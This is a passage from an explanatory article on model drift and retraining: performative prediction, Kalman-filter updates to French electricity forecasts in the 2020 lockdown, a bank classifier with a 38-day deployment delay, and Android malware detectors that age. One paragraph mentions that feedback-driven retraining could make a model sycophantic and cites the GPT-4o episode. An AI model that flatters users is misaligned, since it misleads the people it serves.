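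- The strong convexity, g, is the minimum curvature of the loss. At a distance u from any point, the loss lies at least gu²/2 above the tangent at that point.
- The smoothness, b, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. It changes by at most b when the data or the parameters move by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if e < g/b, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on its own data. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most e, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most eb. The slope rises by at least g for each unit of θ, so the θ that minimizes the loss moves by at most eb/g. When e < g/b, this is less than one, so each retraining changes the model by less than the last one did.

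Suppose a news site predicts that an article will have θ thousand readers, and displays it more prominently if the prediction is high. A thousand people would read it anyway, and every thousand predicted readers attract another e thousand. The number of readers, in thousands, is then 1 + eθ. Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation, without the news site. With squared error as the loss, g and b are both 2, so retraining converges if e is below one. The model that best fits the latest data simply repeats the last number of readers:

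next θ = 1 + eθ

| Number of retrainings | Prediction if e = 0.5 | Prediction if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 13.188 |

With e = 0.5, the prediction approaches 2 and its error halves with each retraining. With e = 1.5, the error grows by half each time, even though every new model fits the latest data perfectly, but a real site would eventually run out of readers. If readers respond at once, retraining daily instead of weekly reaches the last row in five days instead of five weeks, whether the predictions converge or diverge.

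### When retraining does not settle

The condition e < g/b is sufficient, but retraining sometimes converges without it. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to improve their scores. Retraining converged when these changes were small and oscillated when they were large. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even when convergence is certain, the model only approaches the stable point, so engineers have to decide when to stop.

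A bigger difficulty is that people often act only when a prediction passes a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can have a large effect. Suppose a navigation app diverts drivers from a road when the predicted chance of a jam is at least 50%, and the road always jams unless drivers are diverted. After a day with a jam, the retrained model predicts another, so the app diverts drivers and the road stays clear. The next model therefore predicts a clear road, the app doesn't divert drivers, and the road jams again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which retraining alternates like this forever, and notes that such thresholds are common in practice. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) say the assumption that a model's influence is weak and gradual is false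 in practice.

One proposal is to choose at random among several models. A traffic app, for example, could switch randomly between predicting a 49% chance of a jam, which causes one, and a 50% chance, which prevents one. Jams then occur on half of the days, and the average squared error is 0.255. No fixed prediction could do better than 0.25 on the same days, so retraining would gain almost nothing. The forecasts are stable but not very useful to a driver.

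For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo prove that such a mixture always exists, however strongly the models affect the data. Their method finds one after roughly d × ln(1/a) releases, where d is the number of parameters and a is the acceptable error. With ten parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 46 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors. An earlier method could need about 10,000 if the number grows with the square of 1/a. The difference matters for companies that collect plenty of data but release a new model only a few dozen times a year, which are the ones Farina and Perdomo have in mind. At one release every five hours, Cursor could make about 1,750 a year. But language models have billions of parameters and their losses are not convex, so the result does not apply to them directly.

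A model can be stable without having the lowest loss. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, an event has a 60% chance of happening when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which matches the resulting chance. But a forecast of 66.7% has a slightly lower squared error (0.2333 against 0.2344), even though the true chance is then only 63.3%, because the higher forecast makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict. A company that minimises error in this way may change people's behaviour without intending to.

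Stability also depends on what the loss measures. If the loss counts disapproval, retraining could converge to a model that flatters its users and therefore has a low loss. The GPT-4o episode involved a single update with several changes, so it does not demonstrate such a loop, but it does show that frequent retraining is useful only when the feedback measures what matters. Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is a reasonable measure of Tab's usefulness, so Cursor can benefit from retraining every two hours. Retraining GPT-4o that often on thumbs-up ratings would probably have made it sycophantic sooner.

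## Electricity demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdown in France

When France went into lockdown in March 2020, electricity demand changed almost overnight. Forecasters get feedback within a day, and it is rarely misleading because meters measure exactly what the forecasts predict. Engineers could correct a forecast each day with a few lines of arithmetic, but forecasts for the first days were still inaccurate because one day's demand is weak evidence of the next day's.

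### The standard model

Electricity is expensive to store, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Suppliers and grid operators forecast the next day's demand and schedule power stations to meet it. If the forecast is too high, some stations start up unnecessarily. The paper *Forecasting time series with constraints* cites an estimate that a 1% reduction in error saves utilities several hundred thousand dollars per gigawatt (GW) of peak demand.

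Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied the kind of model that EDF, the main French electricity supplier, relies on. It is a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up separate effects:

demand = day of the week + time of year + temperature + past demand + long-term trend + noise

Most of the effects are smooth curves that engineers fit to several years of data. The temperature curve is high on freezing days, when people heat their homes, and low on mild ones. Other curves use averages of past temperatures, because buildings cool slowly. Each model also uses demand from one day and one week earlier. There are 48 models, one for each half-hour of the day.

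The GAM's error is usually around 1%, but it rose to around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. The model treated a mild Tuesday in March like any other mild Tuesday, although most businesses were closed and the daily pattern of demand resembled a Saturday's. One of its inputs, the previous day's demand, reflected the lockdown, but the model had learned how demand changes from one day to the next in a normal week. For example, it added the usual increase from Sunday to Monday, although people were no longer going back to work.

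There was too little lockdown data to fit a new model. Obst and colleagues therefore kept the existing model's curves and multiplied each effect by a factor that they could adjust every day, which left only ten numbers to update for each half-hour. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (Keisler and Brégère, 2024) describes a stricter version, in which engineers use past demand only to recalibrate the main model, not as an input to it, so they can still forecast if the data feed fails.

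### A Kalman update by hand

To adjust the factors, Obst and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It is easiest to follow with a single number, such as the normal level of demand at 8 pm after allowing for the weather and the calendar. The filter rests on two assumptions. The level changes every day by a random amount with variance Q, and each day's demand differs from the level by random noise with variance σ². P is the variance of the current estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is. Each day's update has three steps:

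1. gain = P / (P + σ²)
2. new estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual demand − old estimate)
3. new P = (1 − gain) × P + Q

Suppose the estimate is 60 GW, σ² is 1, Q is 0.05 and P is 0.25. The gain is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If a lockdown cuts demand to 50 GW, the new estimate is 60 + 0.2 × (50 − 60) = 58 GW. The new P is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the gain stays at 0.2. If demand remains at 50 GW, every update removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the estimate falls to 56.4 GW, then 55.1 GW. The estimate takes 11 days to come within 1 GW of the new level.

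The gain always settles at a value that depends only on the ratio of assumed drift to noise. Setting the new P equal to the old one gives:

gain² / (1 − gain) = Q/σ²

The table shows what different ratios imply. The last column gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) when the level does not change. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors. With noise of 1 GW, no method could achieve an RMSE below 1 GW.

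| Q/σ² | Gain | Days to remove 90% of a lasting change | RMSE when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 0.05 | 45 | 1.01 GW |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 11 | 1.05 GW |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.15 GW |
| 3.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.29 GW |

With a gain of 0.8, the filter adapts to a lockdown in two days, but it also follows noise. If demand drops by 3 GW for a single day, the next forecast will be 2.4 GW too low. With a gain of 0.05, the forecast will be only 0.15 GW too low, but the filter takes over six weeks to adapt to a lasting change.

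### Retuning the filter for an abrupt break

Obst and colleagues tested three settings. One, the static filter, sets Q to zero, so it treats the factors as constants and gives every past day the same weight. In the one-number version, its gain after n days is about 1/n, so after eight years of data, a surprise of 10 GW would move the estimate by about 3 megawatts (MW).

The dynamic filter uses the values of Q that best fit the data from 2012 to August 2019. Those years contained nothing like a lockdown, so the resulting gain suits ordinary drift. The third setting adds a reset, which makes Q as large as the noise variance on the first day of lockdown and then returns it to its usual value.

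In the example above, the reset raises P to 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and the gain to 0.55. The gain then falls to 0.37, 0.30 and 0.26 over the next three days and continues towards 0.2. After four days the remaining error is 1.5 GW, compared with 4.1 GW without the reset. The reset is stronger in the real system because the uncertainty of all ten factors adds up, giving an initial gain of about 0.9 by a rough calculation.

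A method could also estimate Q automatically from the latest errors. But Goude, Obst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdowns in France*, a later presentation of the same work, that such methods always have some latency. A few large errors have to occur before the estimate of Q rises. The government had announced the lockdown, so finding its date did not require a drift detector.

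### Errors before and during lockdown

The models were trained on half-hourly national demand up to August 2019. The table gives the RMSE in MW for three later periods, with the average percentage error in brackets. For the "fine-tuned" version, Obst and colleagues adjusted all of the GAM's coefficients to recent French data, instead of only the ten factors.

| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
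|---|---|---|---|
| GAM without updates | 1,085 (1.4%) | 2,961 (4.8%) | 1,753 (3.1%) |
| Static Kalman filter | 1,077 (1.4%) | 2,923 (4.8%) | 1,588 (2.9%) |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 979 (1.3%) | 2,351 (3.7%) | 1,002 (1.9%) |
| Dynamic filter with reset | as above | 1,902 (2.7%) | 854 (1.6%) |
| Fine-tuned on French data | not used | 1,917 (2.8%) | 938 (1.8%) |
| Adjusted with Italian data only | not used | 2,364 (4.1%) | 2,713 (6.1%) |
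| Italian data, then French | not used | 1,912 (2.8%) | 905 (1.7%) |

In the first month, the dynamic filter reduced the GAM's error by 21%, or 36% with the reset. The reset mattered more than the usual value of Q. A static filter with the same reset did almost as well as the dynamic one in the first month (1,954 MW) and equally well afterwards (855 MW).

Obst and colleagues describe the accuracy as close to that before the pandemic. This is fair for the second period, when the percentage error was 1.6%, compared with 1.3% before lockdown, but in the first month the error was still twice as high as before. They also had two advantages over live forecasters, since they used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts and designed their methods after seeing how demand had changed.

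The errors were largest at the start of the lockdown. A reset makes the filter respond faster to the first day's data, but it can't improve the forecast for that day because the reset contains no information about whether demand will rise or fall. Over the first two days, the RMSE was 3,005 MW without updates and 2,674 MW with the reset.

### Learning from Italy's earlier lockdown

Italy had locked down a week earlier, so its data showed the likely direction of the change. Obst and colleagues used them as follows:

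1. Fit a similar GAM to Italian demand from 2015 to 2019.
2. Adjust its coefficients to Italian data from 28 February 2020 onwards, in 50 to 100 small steps.
3. Multiply the change in each coefficient by the ratio of French to Italian demand, and add it to the matching coefficient in the French model.

Adjusting the model with Italian data gave an RMSE of 1,984 MW over the first two days, a third lower than without updates. The advantage didn't last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April, the model adjusted only with Italian data was 55% worse than the GAM without updates.

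The remedy was to continue fine-tuning on French data. Over the first month, however, starting from the Italian adjustments lowered the error by only 5 MW, from 1,917 to 1,912 MW. Data from a place that changes earlier are useful for a few days, until local data arrive. They would be much more useful in a system whose labels arrive a month late, provided the two places change in the same way. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* applies this idea within France by reusing adapted GAMs from some local networks to forecast demand in others, and reports good results during the first lockdown.

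An even simpler fix was to treat every day as a Saturday. On its own, this forecast was much worse than the GAM, with an RMSE of 3,970 MW in the first month. But it was too low while the other forecasts were too high. If one forecast is 2 GW too high and another is 3 GW too low, weighting them 60% and 40% cancels the errors. Obst and colleagues combined all their forecasts in a mixture, weighting each by how well it had done so far. Including the Saturday forecast lowered the mixture's RMSE from 2,014 to 1,636 MW, the best result for that month. Anyone who had looked at the first few days of lockdown demand could have added this rule, though by the second period it made the mixture slightly worse.

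### The energy crisis and calmer years

Later tests support the use of Kalman filters, starting with a forecasting competition for the unstable period after the first lockdowns. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* describes the winning entry, which used the family of models that Kalman filters track. Its average error was about 8% lower than the runner-up's.

French demand fell sharply again in autumn 2022, when energy prices were very high, many nuclear plants were offline and the government asked people to save electricity. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) estimate that demand from October to February was 10.6% below the level expected from the weather and the calendar. Demand took about five weeks to fall to this level and stayed there for months. A filter can follow this kind of change much more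 easily than an overnight one.

Doumèche and colleagues tested several methods on that winter. The dynamic Kalman filter had an RMSE of 1.4 GW, about 39% lower than the 2.3 GW of a GAM without updates. The static filter again helped little, at 2.1 GW. Adding mobile-phone data on how many people were at work also reduced errors, but it helped the GAM less than updating the model did. With the phone data, the GAM's error fell to 2.17 GW and the dynamic filter's to 1.20 GW.

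*Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) reports a lower error for the same winter, 1.14 GW, with a different method that fits a slowly varying correction to each effect. The rate at which the corrections could vary was chosen using data from the first COVID-19 lockdown instead of the months just before the test. This is a sensible way to prepare for an abrupt change, but the test period was already known to contain one. If no such change occurs, a model tuned this way will produce the unnecessary noise shown in the last column of the gain table.

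Holidays cause a similar problem, since demand drops for a day and then returns to normal. In the 2025 paper, excluding holidays and the days next to them lowered the dynamic filter's RMSE from 1.4 to 1.1 GW. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) pause the filter on holidays, which amounts to setting its gain to zero for changes that will not last.

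Drobac and colleagues used a calmer test period, from January 2024 to June 2026. For forecasts two days ahead, a Kalman filter lowered the GAM's RMSE from 1,504 to 1,280 MW, or 15%. In the months before the 2020 lockdown, the reduction was 10%. So the filter still helps in ordinary conditions, but much less than in a crisis. Some of the 15% may come from the GAM's age, since nobody refitted it for two and a half years. The study doesn't show how much of the gain an occasional refit would have achieved.

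A better model can matter as much as daily updates in such a period. TiDE, a neural network that Drobac and colleagues trained once on data up to 2023, had an RMSE of 1,205 MW, significantly lower than the adapted GAM's. Its inputs included the past week's demand, so it could follow some changes without an update. Chronos-2, a large general-purpose forecasting model that they used without any training on French demand, had an RMSE of 1,774 MW, worse than even the fixed GAM's. Their own method, which combines a Kalman filter with detailed summaries of recent temperature and demand, was the most accurate, at 1,168 MW. Without the filter, its error was 8% higher.

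Some of the remaining error comes from the weather forecast, which no update to the demand model can correct. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) used real weather forecasts with an adaptive GAM to predict demand 24 hours ahead. In 2024, the RMSE was 1,000 MW with the best single weather source and 957 MW with an unweighted average of the demand forecasts based on three sources.

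## A bank's transaction classifier with a 38-day delay

A bank that wants people to check each new model before using it cannot correct its model every day, as the French forecasters could. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this delay at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*. Labels arrive there after about 10 days, and quality checks and manual validation take another 28. The newest data used to train a model are therefore 38 days old when it enters service.

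According to Simonetto's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024), the bank uses machine learning to flag suspicious transactions, which staff then inspect by hand. The labels come from a later automated financial analysis. The bank cannot use online learning because its security policy forbids feeding live data to a model without manual checks.

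### The replay and its score

Simonetto and colleagues had 1,093,587 labelled transactions from 5.6 years, or about 535 a day. The bank's real model was too sensitive to share, so they built a similar one with the bank's guidance. Their model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether to accept or refuse a transaction. The bank uses trees because regulation requires it to be able to interpret automated decisions. The team trained the forest on the first 400,000 transactions and replayed the other 694,000, which cover about three and a half years.

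They compared 16 ways of deciding when to retrain: a fixed schedule and 15 drift detectors. Their score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is harder to inflate than accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of transactions the model rightly refuses, TN the number it rightly accepts, FP the number it wrongly refuses, and FN the number it wrongly accepts. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Suppose the bank should refuse 100 of 1,000 transactions, and the model refuses 100, 60 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 92%, but its MCC is only (60 × 860 − 40 × 40)/90,000, or 0.56, which is close to the scores in the study.

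### What the 39.86% measures

The best strategy scored 0.5909 when new models took over immediately and 0.5871 with the 38-day delay, a difference of less than 1%. Yet according to the paper's abstract, evaluations that ignore delays overestimate by up to 39.86% how well drift detectors mitigate drift.

Simonetto and colleagues do not show how they calculated the 40% figure, but it fits a comparison of gains over never retraining. If a model that is never retrained scores about 0.5776, the best strategy gains 0.0133 without the delay and 0.0095 with it. The first gain is 40% larger than the second, so the delay removed slightly more than a quarter of a small benefit. The 0.5776 baseline is inferred from the 40% figure, but it agrees with the lowest scores in the paper's charts.

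A difference of 0.01 in MCC corresponds to about 3,000 transactions on average. If that applies to the whole replay, the delay led to about 1,140 more misclassified transactions in three and a half years, or roughly one a day. Simonetto and colleagues say even small differences matter to the bank's business, but they don't give the cost of a wrong decision.

### How the bank's model aged

The thesis gives scores for different retraining schedules, each using the latest 400,000 labelled transactions. Its table swaps the "delay" and "no delay" labels, as the averages in the paper show. The version below corrects this. The intervals in days assume 535 transactions a day.

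| Retraining interval | MCC without delay | MCC with a 38-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 transactions (9 days) | 0.5908 | 0.5871 |
| 20,000 (37 days) | 0.5887 | 0.5866 |
| 50,000 (93 days) | 0.5877 | 0.5859 |
| 100,000 (187 days) | 0.5864 | 0.5851 |
| 400,000 (about two years) | 0.5842 | 0.5836 |

The average data age, L + P/2, explains most of the pattern. With the 38-day delay and a nine-day interval, the data are 43 days old on average. With no delay and a 93-day interval, they are 47 days old on average. The two scores are almost the same, at 0.5871 and 0.5877 respectively.

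The loss is far from linear, however. It grows by 0.0037 as the average age rises from 5 to 43 days, and by another 0.0035 from 43 to 412 days, so the first five weeks of extra age add about as much loss as the following year. As described earlier, a modest improvement to a slow pipeline gains little when the loss levels off like this. Going by the table, cutting validation from four weeks to two would reduce the loss by about 0.001, or 300 transactions over the whole replay.

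Simonetto and colleagues tested this change by halving and doubling the deployment delay after tuning the detectors. As expected, halving it gave a better score for any given number of retrainings, and doubling it gave a worse one. A faster pipeline therefore helps whether the bank retrains often or rarely, so the bank doesn't have to choose a retraining policy before speeding up the pipeline.

Retraining could not have prevented all of the model's bad periods. With the bank's original settings and no retraining, the MCC ranged from 0.5169 to 0.6099 on successive batches of 20,000 transactions. It was 0.5595 on the first batch and 0.5443 on the last, a small decline for three and a half years. This is hard to reconcile with the bank's estimate, reported in the thesis, that unattended drift would force it to rebuild the system every year.

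The thesis also examines the three worst drops, using better settings and a model retrained just before each one with no delay. Retraining raised the score from 0.5416 to 0.5454 in one drop, from 0.5433 to 0.5440 in another and from 0.5503 to 0.5718 in the last. Only the last drop was largely excess error. In the other two, the transactions seem to have been harder for any model, although for the earliest drop only a tenth of the retrained model's data was new.

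Choosing better settings made more difference than retraining more often. The bank had chosen its model's settings, such as how far each tree may branch, by testing on a random mix of old and new transactions. Simonetto and colleagues instead tested each candidate only on transactions later than its training data, which is closer to how the bank uses the model. With delays ignored, this raised the MCC by about 0.02 at every retraining interval. Retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 added only another 0.0045. Repeating the search for settings at each retraining brought no further gain.

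With the delay, training on the latest 400,000 transactions gave an average MCC of 0.5857, slightly better than the 0.5841 from the full history. A window of 50,000 was much worse, at 0.5723. For this bank, training on too few examples did more harm than including old data.

### Detectors under delay

Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM alarm, scored highest without the delay. With the delay, the highest scorer was HDDM-W, which compares error rates over time and gives recent results more weight. HDDM-W needed 32 retrainings, while the best schedule needed 136.

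The schedule with 136 retrainings also scored 0.5871, so the detector's advantage in accuracy is too small to show at four decimal places. However, the detector needed 104 fewer retrainings, which matters because deploying a model costs the bank far more than computing and labelling. Producing a model every nine days, each with 28 days of validation, would also mean that staff always had three models to check.

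Yet little of this may be due to HDDM-W's timing. In the replay, a detector that monitors errors stops checking for drift until the new model is in service, 38 days after the alarm. At most 34 retrainings fit into the three and a half years, and HDDM-W triggered 32, so it behaved much like a schedule that retrains every 40 days. A schedule with 34 retrainings scored 0.5866. Well-timed alarms therefore added at most 0.0005 to the score, or about 150 transactions.

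The effect of delay on the ranking is clearer when the number of retrainings also counts. Simonetto and colleagues looked for settings that no other setting beat on both score and number of retrainings. HDDM-W had two such settings without the delay and 17 with it, while ADWIN monitoring wrong predictions went from three to one. When the team doubled the deployment delay, 16 of HDDM-W's 17 settings remained among the best, but only one did when they halved it. Of the four best schedules, all remained among the best with the halved delay and three did with the doubled delay. A bank that speeds up its validation should therefore retune its detectors but can probably leave a schedule unchanged.

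These rankings are based on differences in the third or fourth decimal place, without confidence intervals, so some of the changes in order are probably due to chance. The rankings still weaken the case for schedules in Dasari's simulation, where a false alarm used up part of a fixed budget. At the bank, a false alarm only delays the next retraining by 38 days.

### Electricity prices, where the old model won

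Simonetto and colleagues repeated the test on a public electricity dataset, where a model predicts every half-hour whether the price will rise or fall. The data cover 943 days, and the original model was trained on roughly the first year. With the bank's 38-day delay, no retraining policy beat this original model, not even retraining every ten days. With a total delay of ten days, retraining triggered by error-monitoring detectors beat the original model if it happened at least 12 times. With fewer retrainings, keeping the original model was still best.

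The age of the data reconciles the two results. Twelve retrainings in the remaining 574 days are 48 days apart, so with a ten-day delay the data are 34 days old on average. With retraining every ten days and a 38-day delay, the average is 43 days. Retraining seems to help with these prices only if the data are less than about five weeks old.

The persistence threshold predicts this for changes that fade. If following a fluctuation stops helping at 34 days, the correlation time is about seven weeks. That number is rough, because a retrained model learns from many weeks of data rather than copying an old price. The original model may also have benefited from training data that covered every season once, which a shorter window would not. At the bank, by contrast, even a model retrained once in two years did better than one that was never retrained, so at least some of the changes there lasted.

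The 38-day delay is artificial for electricity, where yesterday's prices are known today, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a newer model is better. Sadeghian and colleagues found something similar with their system, which chooses between retraining, alerting and rolling back. On one group of data streams, cutting the label delay from 800 steps to 200 or to zero improved the system's overall results. On another stream, INSECTS, removing the delay made the results much worse. Quick labels may have led the system to react to temporary changes, but this is only a guess.

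### Late labels in image recognition

The bank study varies the deployment delay and keeps the label delay fixed. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does the opposite with streams of photographs. At each step, the model classifies a new batch of images, receives the labels for a batch from several steps earlier, and trains on what it has. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost compared with receiving labels immediately.

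| Label delay | Where a photo was taken | Which landmark it shows | Whether a school portrait shows a boy or a girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 batches | 4.4 | 7.9 | 5 |
| 50 batches | 7.4 | 8.9 | 20.5 |
| 100 batches | 8.5 | 9.4 | 34 |

Accuracy fell with every increase in delay. For locations, it fell from 20.2% to 11.7%, and half of the loss came with the shortest delay. Photos of the same place tend to arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well by repeating recent answers, but even a short delay prevents this. The loss happened too quickly to be due to changes in the world, because a hundred batches are 12,800 photos, less than a day's worth at the dataset's average rate.

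The portraits are closer to ordinary drift. They date from 1930 to 2013, and the model got worse around 1970, when many boys began to wear their hair long. It recovered quickly when labels arrived immediately, but late labels made the drop deeper and longer because the model kept learning from portraits of short-haired boys. The largest losses in the table are somewhat exaggerated, since a delay of 100 batches left the model without labels for the first 34 years.

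Csaba and colleagues also let the model make more training updates per batch. This hardly helped on the location photos at the longest delay. On the landmarks, it raised accuracy, but the gap between early and late labels remained. More updates fit the available examples more closely, but those examples don't reflect what has changed since. On the landmarks, the model even did better when it trained on random older photos instead of the newest labelled batch, which had led it to overfit conditions that had already passed.

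The new images arrive without delay, so a model could learn from them before their labels come. Csaba and colleagues tried 12 existing methods for this, and none reliably beat waiting for the labels, given the same amount of computation. They had more success retraining the model on the old labelled images that most resembled the new ones. This recovered 87% to 100% of the lost accuracy on landmarks, 16% to 33% on locations and almost nothing on portraits. Old examples help when familiar things return, but a model can't learn about a new hairstyle from old portraits. A bank could expect the same method to help when customers return to earlier habits, and to fail against a new kind of fraud.

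*WISE-ATTA* (2026) tested models that adapt while in use and request labels for some of the images. In the worst case, the error rate rose from 58% to 93% as the label delay grew from zero to 200 batches.

### What four weeks of validation buy

In the bank replay, every retrained model goes into service after the delay, regardless of its quality. Validation therefore adds delay but never prevents a mistake, so shortening it is bound to look like an improvement. The thesis contains some evidence of what validation can find.

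Simonetto tested the bank's transaction models against deliberate manipulation. An automated attack makes small, realistic changes to the inputs to change the model's decision. For example, a customer's largest transaction can't be smaller than the average one. Under attack, one model was right 43.3% of the time, and another, trained to resist such changes, was right 75.5% of the time. On ordinary transactions, their MCCs were almost identical, at 0.418 and 0.415. A bank that compared only the MCCs could replace the robust model with the fragile one without noticing the loss of robustness. In an interview in the University of Luxembourg's *Academic excellence powers real world banking innovation* (2025), Simonetto recalls that the bank wasn't sure how well its models would work on unfamiliar data.

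This supports testing the model more than it supports spending four weeks on the tests, because a computer can run the attack without a waiting period. Other checks do need time. Large payment processors commonly run a new model alongside the old one before letting it make decisions, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), and observation periods of 120 days or more are common for fraud models. If BGL BNP Paribas used its 28 days for such a trial, labels would arrive in time for the first 18 days of transactions. Halving the trial to 14 days would leave only four days with labels, or about 2,100 transactions instead of 9,600, which is very few for comparing two models that differ in the third decimal place.

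By a rough calculation, without the 28 days of validation, a model retrained every nine days would score about 0.589 instead of 0.587 and classify about 600 more transactions correctly over three and a half years. Validation has to prevent at least that many errors to justify the delay. Suppose that without it, a faulty model would occasionally enter service, score 0.05 too low and stay for 40 days. Each one would misclassify about 460 more transactions, so validation would have to stop two of them. If the bank noticed the fault as soon as labels arrived and rolled back after ten days, each faulty model would add only about 120 errors, and validation would have to stop five or six.

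The calculation assumes that every wrong decision costs the same, and it leaves out the checkers' wages. It also leaves out faults that would not show up in the labels until somebody exploited them, such as the weakness to manipulation. Rolling back after ten days is no substitute for testing for those faults before release.

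## Android malware detectors

Android malware detectors age much faster than the bank's model did, partly because malware writers profit when a detector misses their apps. Most of the delay in updating the bank's model came from checks before release. For malware detectors, the slow stage is labelling, because an expert may have to take an app apart to find out what it does.

Android malware detectors often examine an app without running it. DREBIN, a well-known method, records which permissions the app requests, which system functions it calls and which network addresses its code contains. A linear classifier then adds up the weights of the features present. Rewriting an app can change these features, whether the author wants to escape detection or just to add a function.

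### Why a random split hides ageing

In published tests, detectors have reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, catching nearly all the malware with very few false alarms. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that the way researchers choose and divide their data inflates such scores.

Researchers usually test Android malware detectors with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the apps at random into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has served as the test. A model can therefore be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. The random split matters because malware comes in families of closely related apps. Even if a family has only three members, there is only about a 1% chance that the training data contains neither relative of a test app. In real use, the training data contains no examples of a new family when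 it first appears.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, which classifies apps by how their functions call each other. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Division of the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
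| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. In that row, DREBIN's score is a third lower than with a random split, and MaMaDroid's is more than 60% lower.

### Three rules and the area under time

TESSERACT is also the name of the team's evaluation software, which enforces three rules:

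1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a model may learn to recognise the date, for example from a system function that didn't exist when the older apps came out.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which Pendlebury and colleagues put at about 10% for Android.

Breaking the third rule can hide ageing completely. When 90% of the training and test apps were malicious, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the apps in the right order. A program that flags every app as malicious would score 0.95 on the same data.

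To summarise how a detector ages, the team calculates F1 for each month and takes the area under the resulting curve. With N months and a score of f(k) in month k, the area under time (AUT) is:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A detector that made no mistakes would have an AUT of 1. Over the 24 test months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64.

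A single AUT value can hide when the errors occur. DREBIN was better than the neural network for the first few months and worse later, so the better choice depends on how soon engineers will replace the model. The AUT should cover the period the model will be in service.

### Twelve years of apps

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted decision trees, which did best on the held-back months.

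| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The first row slightly overstates the detector's performance because the apps from December 2013 are older than much of the training data. More importantly, almost all the decline in performance came from missed malware. False alarms became rarer, so a company that judged its detector by complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving.

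F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute the drops to drift, but the mix of apps probably contributed. They aimed for equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, which breaks TESSERACT's third rule, but found too little malware to do this in 2017 and from 2023 onwards. A detector that catches 36% of malware and flags 1.3% of benign apps has an F1 of 0.52 if half the apps are malicious, but only 0.36 if 2% are. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on this mix, so it is better evidence of ageing.

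The same models' performance declined differently on API Graph, an older collection. The decision trees trained on apps from 2012 had an F1 of 0.86 in 2013, 0.67 in 2014 and an average of 0.68 from 2015 to 2018. Most of the loss came early, as it did at the bank.

### Retraining when the inputs change

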